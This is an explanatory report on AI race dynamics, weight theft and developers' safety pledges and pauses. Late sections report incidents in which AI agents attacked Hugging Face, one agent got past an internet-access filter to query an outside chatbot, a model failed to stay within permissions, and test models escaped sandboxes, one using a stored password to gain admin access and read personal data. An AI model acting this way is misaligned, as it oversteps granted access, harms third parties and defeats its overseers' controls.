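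The size of the lead doesn't appear in either boundary. In this model, whether restraint is possible depends on what the leader expects from its rival. The lead affects when a leader that is willing to pause should do so. Such a leader may first move a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then stop until safety research or the rival catches up. It doesn't try to keep a three-month margin over the rival, because a rival that catches up will start pacing itself too. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops.

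Companies also keep finished models to themselves for a while, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can race in secret for six months before a release reveals it. If safety advances at half of full speed, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. When the danger is in the middle range and the risk has a low enough ceiling, pacing survives only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track progress inside the companies. Their finding is a problem for the release delays in the previous section, which would hide each American company's progress from the others.

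Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), deals with firms that can only stop for good. If each firm learns very late that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, because neither can get the other to stop in time by stopping first. If they learn quickly enough, both always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second. If a firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When firms have moderate trust in each other's willingness to stop, learning slightly faster can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

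Visibility is dangerous in Armstrong's model and mostly helpful in these two, because Armstrong's teams can only use what they learn to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. Frontier development takes years and companies revise their plans often, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits it better. Armstrong's model may fit the final stretch, if one decision about one model settles the race.

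### The careful leader and the reckless follower

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. Racing improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses. The other inputs are the capability gap, the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the winner's advantage (W, from 0 to 1) and the harm from losing control of the AI (C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win).

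The paper names four outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. In Trust, each will pause if the other does, but each fears being the only one to pause. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

The paper's formulas allow a direct test of whether a longer lead increases caution. The table uses the paper's case of bitter rivals, with W set to 1 and little technical uncertainty. Each entry is the lowest value of C at which a state chooses to pause.

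| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if the follower does | Follower pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | any value | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose both states think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, so C is 2. If they are level, a joint pause can hold as long as each trusts the other. If the leader's chance of winning is 73 per cent, the follower won't join a pause and the leader won't pause alone, so both race. At 88 per cent, the leader pauses even though the follower races.

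That last case is still safer than a race. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 6, because a catastrophe can now happen only if the follower wins. But the leader's caution raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

With these numbers, a longer lead makes the leader more careful and the follower less so, and a medium lead is the worst of the three. The exact figures depend on assumed inputs, and the 15 per cent is the authors' reading of expert surveys. The pattern doesn't depend much on those inputs, since a state that is losing always has more to gain from cutting corners.

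*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. In that model, disaster hits everyone, and coming second leaves a player worse off. A player that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway gets little protection from holding back. In Roussel's model, by contrast, a state can still reduce the danger by pausing, because it may win the race and build the safe system itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one careful developer makes the world safer when others are close behind, the same question that came up about American companies two to four months apart.

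### What players did in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of this on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 players online and paired them, with each player acting as a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

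The player who got furthest won 100 points, far more than anyone could collect along the way. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this rose with the number of times the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The experiment supported neither of the two hypotheses registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

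The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

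The pattern reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, with those further ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often. The reversal is small enough that it may be noise. If it is real, a lead won by cutting corners doesn't make people stop.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In both versions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe.

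The leads weren't assigned at random. A player fell behind by choosing Safe while the other chose Unsafe, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being behind from the effect of having been careful and regretted it. Each player's risk affected only that player, whereas the AI disasters in the models harm everyone. Anonymous players earning points in a short game also differ greatly from a company with thousands of staff. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the work. The experiment is weak evidence that a lead makes people careful, and somewhat better evidence that people become careless when others are.

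### A prize that nobody can steal

None of these models includes a thief, though some people think that protection against thieves would make a race worse. The Effective Altruism Forum post on weight security gives the simplest version of this view. If a rival can steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead won't last long. Good security makes the lead last longer, so winning becomes more valuable, losing becomes more painful, and the incentive to race increases. The post presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

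Gan's model of three American companies illustrates how much the size of the commercial prize could matter. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on research in the period between automated coding and AI better than the best human experts. A disaster at one company ruins them all, and a company that reaches such AI early is more likely to win the prize.

In the baseline, the companies race through the period in 18 months, using half their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they all followed a rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent is an input based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, so only the comparisons are informative.

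Gan assumes that the prize is half of what the companies have at stake. If it were a quarter, they would spend about 8 per cent of their compute on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were three quarters, they would spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81 per cent. If security against theft makes the prize larger, it pushes companies towards spending more on research and raises the chance of catastrophe.

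By the same formulas, a moderate lead does little to reduce a company's incentive to hurry. In the baseline, when the three companies are level, arriving a month earlier raises a company's expected payoff by about 2.5 per cent by improving its odds of winning. The gain is about 2.4 per cent for a company 6.5 months ahead of two level rivals, 2.1 per cent for one a year ahead, and 1.3 per cent for one two years ahead. So a two-year lead, the length in Amodei's example, would roughly halve the incentive, while a lead as long as the American one over China would barely change it. Gan models domestic companies competing for a commercial prize, though, and the prize in a contest between countries might behave differently.

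Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly if each published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. This isn't quite an argument for leaky laboratories, since a thief takes findings without publishing its own, usually some time after the leader has them, and the leader still profits in the meantime. Gan adds that real publication comes with delays and also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

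In Levin's LessWrong thread, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, made a different case against tight security. He worried that rivals who couldn't see each other's models would fear they were behind, and compared the problem to counting nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries are level, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If that possibility frightens them enough, each invests more to be safe, sees the other doing the same, and invests more again, so the race speeds up although neither wanted it to. Habryka guessed that the best outcome might be for major nations to have access to each other's models. He also argued that companies have less reason to rush when others can catch up almost at once, but he thought this mattered less than being able to check rivals' progress. He said he wasn't confident about any of this.

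Another participant suggested giving rivals limited access to a model so that they could test it without having a copy. Habryka replied that a country would struggle to tell whether it was testing the other side's best model or a deliberately weakened one.

Levin objected to the nuclear comparison because stealing a model gives the thief a working copy, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't add to a country's own. Levin also argued that a model that does AI research can speed up the work on its successor, while having more warheads doesn't help a country build the next ones much faster. Habryka agreed that this was an important argument against letting such models spread.

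Fudenberg and Koh's results support Habryka on the value of seeing what a rival is doing, but they also show that theft is a poor way to see it. In their models, prompt news that one firm has slowed down calms the other. A stolen file shows what the rival had built by the day of the theft, but not whether training has continued since, and the leader learns nothing about the thief.

### When security arrives

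In the most useful reply in the thread, a participant argued that the question is when strong security will arrive, not whether it will. They imagined a company that, mainly to make money, builds a model able to speed up AI research tenfold while its security is still weak. The risk of theft doesn't deter the company, and China steals the model at once. The American government then secures the company, so later models are safe from spies, but China's research is now moving much faster and the United States feels it must race to stay ahead.

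This sequence has the drawbacks of both situations. The theft has already removed the lead that might have given the company time, and the security that follows gives developers a reason to race for the next model, because the winner can keep it.

Roussel's formulas can illustrate this if a lower winner's advantage (W) represents a prize that spies will soon share. When two states are level and W is 0.7, a joint pause can hold once C reaches about 0.8. If strong security then raises W to 1, the threshold doubles to 1.6. For any C between those values, adding strong security after the theft makes a race certain where a pause had been possible.

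If strong security had been in place before the theft, the leader would have kept its lead. In the same model, keeping the lead helps only if it is large. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning will pause alone once C reaches 1.4. At 73 per cent, C must reach 4.3 before the leader will pause alone, and the follower won't join a pause while C is below 2.8. The reply shows convincingly that late security is worse than early security, but not that early security leads to a pause. Both sides may still race if the lead is moderate.

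The participant also considered that a company with weak security might have to pause to fix it before going further. They doubted this would happen if progress was fast, and thought the pause might come too early, since the time to pause is when the company already has the powerful model and can study it.

Habryka doubts that strong security will arrive at all. He expects that, without heroic efforts, states will be able to steal nearly anything that thousands of employees need to use or that is connected to the internet. If he is right, no developer could protect its lead for long, which greatly weakens both the worry that good security will encourage racing and any plan that relies on a protected lead.

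### Does talk of a lead start the race?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that a race between the United States and China has three dangers: the rival may win, the competition may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could provoke it into doing so. They mention that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

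The mechanism is what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself alarm another, which responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues write that AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count AI capabilities the way states count missiles, and the two sides may reach very different views of who is ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same three authors, makes a related case. It presents the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It rejects that argument partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and speed reduces safety on both sides. The players who answered Unsafe with Unsafe in the experiment behaved in roughly this way, though a game is limited evidence about governments.

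This objection applies to the argument about theft even if everyone making that argument is sincere. A Chinese official who reads that America needs a lead of 12 to 24 months to be careful will see a plan to secure that lead. The official cannot confirm that the Americans would use it for safety, and has good reason to try to shorten it, including by spying.

Defenders of the lead answer that the race has already begun. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that if America stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Alibaba's plan shows that one large Chinese company is racing, but does not show that the Chinese government is. The institute's argument is also against stopping alone, whereas Rendall and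 colleagues want the United States to combine its own safety measures with cooperative ones.

Amodei's preference for holding the rival back, rather than speeding up, answers the objection better. Guarding weights is even milder than restricting chips, since it takes nothing from China that it had a right to. It also removes a source of conflict, such as the theft that sets off the crisis in *AI 2027*.

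But even a defensive measure lengthens the lead, and Rendall and colleagues worry about how China will see that. They note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. If China expects this too, it has less to fear from being behind. Once American companies can keep their model weights from state spies, China loses that reassurance and will want to know how the companies intend to use the extra time.

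## What developers have promised to do with a lead

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published promises that tie their caution to what their rivals do. Both have loosened these promises over the years, and in most cases the company that made a promise also decides whether it still applies.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers the case in which another developer is ahead. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to agree the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

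A promise like this gives the leader more time, but it also makes theft matter much more. In the earlier example, developer A was twelve months ahead of B and four months ahead of C, and wanted a three-month margin, so it had one month of slack. If C stepped aside, A would have nine months of slack. If spies then cut A's lead over B to five months, A would have only two months left. The same theft while C was still competing would not reduce A's one month of slack.

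OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed. An outsider could have seen whether OpenAI stopped competing, but not whether the conditions for stopping had been met. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause and a cap on what shareholders could earn among the parts of the company's structure meant to give it the right incentives.

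OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that, according to Euronews (2026), leave out its Charter's promise to step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. In the 2025 update, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

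Those last two conditions get easier to meet as the rival gets more careless. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, and once a dangerous model is freely available, a second one adds less to the overall risk.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outsiders would learn from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had lowered its requirements, but they would have to trust the company's assessment of the risk.

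The trigger is a release, so the size of OpenAI's lead doesn't matter here. A spy agency that stole a model and kept it for its own use wouldn't set it off, but a company that published stolen weights could, and so could a rival that released a model it built itself. UK AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tests, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If that gap holds, a model that OpenAI considers high-risk may have an equivalent without safeguards within about half a year.

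OpenAI may change or drop the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version when it announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of that version, had complained that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

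### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to make a simpler promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The pledge made no exception for a rival's progress, but Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

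Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. The latest version considered here, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from July. It has three commitments that depend on competitors:

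| Situation | What Anthropic must have | What it promises | Could theft by a careless rival end the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Yes |
| Rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | Yes |
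| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it cuts risk significantly and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay | No |

Both promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if AI tools were the only thing keeping it from slowing down. Without such a model, Anthropic could be a year ahead of everyone and have no duty under these clauses to use any of that lead for safety.

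Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The current version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Neither statement obliges it to pause.

Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead in months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. Anthropic must then explain in a published risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

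Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and can leave things out of the public version. At least 200 employees see the full text. If the report covers a highly capable model and the cuts are significant, an outside reviewer also sees nearly everything and publishes a commentary. Outsiders would probably learn that Anthropic had decided its lead was gone, though perhaps months later, and they would have little way to check that judgement. Anthropic also commissions a compliance review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

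### How theft can cancel the promise

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model, has clear evidence that every competitor is more than nine months behind, and expects to need six months to show that the model is safe. Two months later, spies copy the weights. If Anthropic concludes that it has lost its lead, it could skip the remaining four months of safety work.

Whether a developer still has a duty to delay after a theft depends on how it measures its lead. If it compares the two sides' current models, it has no lead and no duty to delay, because the thief now has the same model. The lead may still be long if the developer counts the months until the thief could overtake it. In Levin's example, the thief needed 40 months to reach superintelligence from the stolen model and the leader needed eight, so a leader using that count would still have a duty to delay. Anthropic doesn't specify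 either method.

The standard of proof also makes it easier to go ahead than to delay. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody is close before the duty to delay begins, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A credible rumour of a theft might be enough to end it. A company that never noticed a theft would make the opposite mistake and keep delaying while the thief used its model.

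The promise to match careful rivals is even more fragile, because it holds only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. If one careless company acquired such a model by theft and Anthropic counted it as a competitor, the condition would fail even if all the American companies had excellent safeguards, so a single theft could end both of Anthropic's duties to delay.

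Anthropic's policy partly guards against this, because any argument that a highly capable model is safe must address theft of its weights. For such models, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, strong enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to succeed. A leading developer that kept this promise would therefore have to spend part of its delay protecting the weights, which are exposed until that work is done. The requirement also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company could do the security work before there are finished weights to steal.

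### Why make caution depend on rivals?

Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

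*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. The new policy removes much of that incentive but not all of it, because a company that is ahead still commits itself to a delay if it declares its model highly capable.

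The argument about weak protections is strongest if the next company to take the lead is careless. But the closest rivals are other American companies. If they are about as careful as Anthropic, Anthropic would lose money and influence by falling behind one of them, but the world wouldn't obviously be less safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a company makes good safety practices attractive and competitors copy them. He accepts in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying ahead. thezvi responds that Anthropic encourages everyone to race to superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi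 sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out or why he would then stop.

A promise that depends on rivals may still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pace with safety if each expects the other to do so, and Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors could encourage that. But the competitors would need to see that Anthropic was keeping its promise, and Anthropic's own test requires strong evidence about all its competitors at once.

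thezvi, writing after OpenAI cancelled a release in September, proposed something much easier to check. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he suggested that Anthropic hold back any new model in its two strongest lines until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or somebody plausibly caught up with Claude Opus 5.5. This promise also depends on a lead, but it has an end date, and outsiders could see most of the events that would cancel it. A secret theft is an exception, because a thief might catch up without anyone outside knowing.

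### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would bind every frontier developer, whatever its lead. He lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, that the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

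The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would start when a new model arrives, so nobody would have to judge how far behind the competition is. Embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" could check whether the company had waited. thezvi doubts that the evaluators will see enough, because companies have already been reluctant to give evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

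According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic has decided on its own to wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to improve later ones. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei suggests for everyone.

The difference makes sense for a company with close rivals. After a 90-day wait, a developer would do its AI research with tools about three months older than its best model. A leader that did this alone would give up most or all of its advantage in research tools over American companies two to four months behind, but would keep an advantage of about three and a half months over a Chinese company six and a half months behind. A leader that waited 14 days would give up little of its advantage over any of them, but would also have little time for testing.

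Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the pace would be "too fast" even with the longer waits, and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous, so companies could carry on as before with an official "stamp of approval". The project's version of the speed limit, described earlier, would last nine months.

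Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doesn't believe Anthropic will act on it. He points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported, an industry draft from October, would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has said he will make passing his principles one of his top priorities. In its June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had also called for the government to have the power to block releases and for developers to protect their weights against well-resourced states.

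Under a law like this, theft wouldn't automatically cancel anyone's duties, but it could cause the law to lose its support. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and thezvi reports that he defends his limits partly by arguing that America's lead is large enough to allow them. A large theft would undermine that argument. It is also uncertain whether such a law will pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects its prospects to improve once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

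### Shared standards without a law

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the whole industry agree on capability thresholds, which developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards are meant to keep careful companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI said its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

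Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI has published figures for its own progress on this measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. So perplexity would be a poor way to tell whether one company still had a lead over another.

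Amodei notes that in September the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. If the accord only advocates them, a company that thought theft had erased its lead could drop them without breaking any rule.

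## What leading developers have done with their leads

A developer's promise to slow down is weak evidence until keeping it means giving something up. Since 2022, leading developers have held back a model or stopped training one for stated safety reasons at least ten times. Some, but not all, of these developers were ahead of their rivals at the time. Developers have held back finished models for months at a time, but their training pauses, which use up more of a lead, have mostly lasted weeks.

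### Two models from the summer of 2022

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. He kept testing its safety internally instead of releasing it, because he wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to the article, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

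Anthropic was probably not ahead, though it had no way of knowing that. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, in August 2022, according to the GPT-4 system card (a report on the model's risks and tests). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to customers. Each company had held its model for about seven months without seeing the other's.

OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4, and said that it spent six months making the model safer. Three months into that period, it launched ChatGPT on an older model, and by February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on an early version of GPT-4.

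OpenAI lost little by waiting, because no rival clearly passed GPT-4 until Claude 3 did so, by some measures, in March 2024. The argument about theft assumes a leader that is far ahead of everyone and spends months on testing, and GPT-4 is the closest of all the cases to that. But OpenAI couldn't have known in 2022 that it was more than a year ahead, so it's hard to say that it chose to use its lead for testing.

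### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had a better idea of its position in 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos. Amodei described the decision in an October post on X, reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

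The public scores support him. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic's restricted preview of Mythos. Its score on Epoch's index was within two points of scaling01's estimate for Mythos, a gap of about six weeks at the frontier's usual pace. For more than five weeks after that release, until June, Anthropic's best model on general sale was Opus 4.7, about 12 weeks behind OpenAI's, so Anthropic had given up its whole public lead for a while.

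Anthropic didn't give up its lead in research, because from February its staff could use Mythos, a strong tool that rivals couldn't buy. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent that month to 26 per cent in August. Other models contributed to that rise, so it wasn't all due to Mythos.

Amodei argues that the delay let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available, though he accepts that Anthropic could have run the restricted release better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post about Anthropic, points out that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

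By October, Anthropic thought Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Defenders therefore had at most eight months from February, or six from the April preview, before a Chinese company had something similar. The months in which Anthropic restricted Mythos helped only the organisations that fixed their systems in that time.

### Pauses after accidents

Several other cases began with something going wrong. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

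OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Two days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The August pause evidently didn't set OpenAI back much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because Astra was impressive.

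OpenAI's September pause went further. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

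OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and by late November Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI announced the pause, so the pause explains only some of the change.

Anthropic also had accidents, which it described in the prospectus, or S-1, that it filed in October before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. This happened because an error during tests with an outside partner left the environment connected to the internet. One early model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system. It then changed settings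 and read somebody's personal data.

Anthropic responded by suspending some cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The pause on those environments lasted several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some of the halted work was safety work, because developers use cyber evaluations to find out what a model can do before they release it.

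Meta also belongs on the list, though less is known about its case. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta's best model was about 16 weeks behind OpenAI's that spring, so the delay didn't use up a lead.

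These accident cases are weak evidence of what a longer lead would do. A company that finds its agents inside someone else's servers would probably stop whether it was a year ahead or a year behind. Its lead may affect how soon it starts again, but OpenAI restarted within weeks in August even though it had a stronger unreleased model.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is different because he says it wasn't prompted by an accident or suspected accident. Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the long first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress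 by January.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of this in the October prospectus, where it said it had "recently" put off pretraining for more than a month because of the danger that its weights and intellectual property would be stolen. The danger of theft therefore did use up time at Anthropic, because the company delayed its next model to keep it from being stolen. The usual argument describes a different loss, in which a rival gains ground by stealing a model, and that did not happen here. Anthropic faced something close to the dilemma Aschenbrenner describes for a developer with weak security, and it chose to wait.

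The prospectus also described the four escapes, so "proactive" may be a slight overstatement, since Anthropic had recently learned how easily a mistake in its own systems could do harm.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists Anthropic's security work. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says that number is typical of what AI is now finding across the industry.

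Anthropic is working on alignment by improving its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning environments. Before it adopts a major new training method, it checks whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting model.

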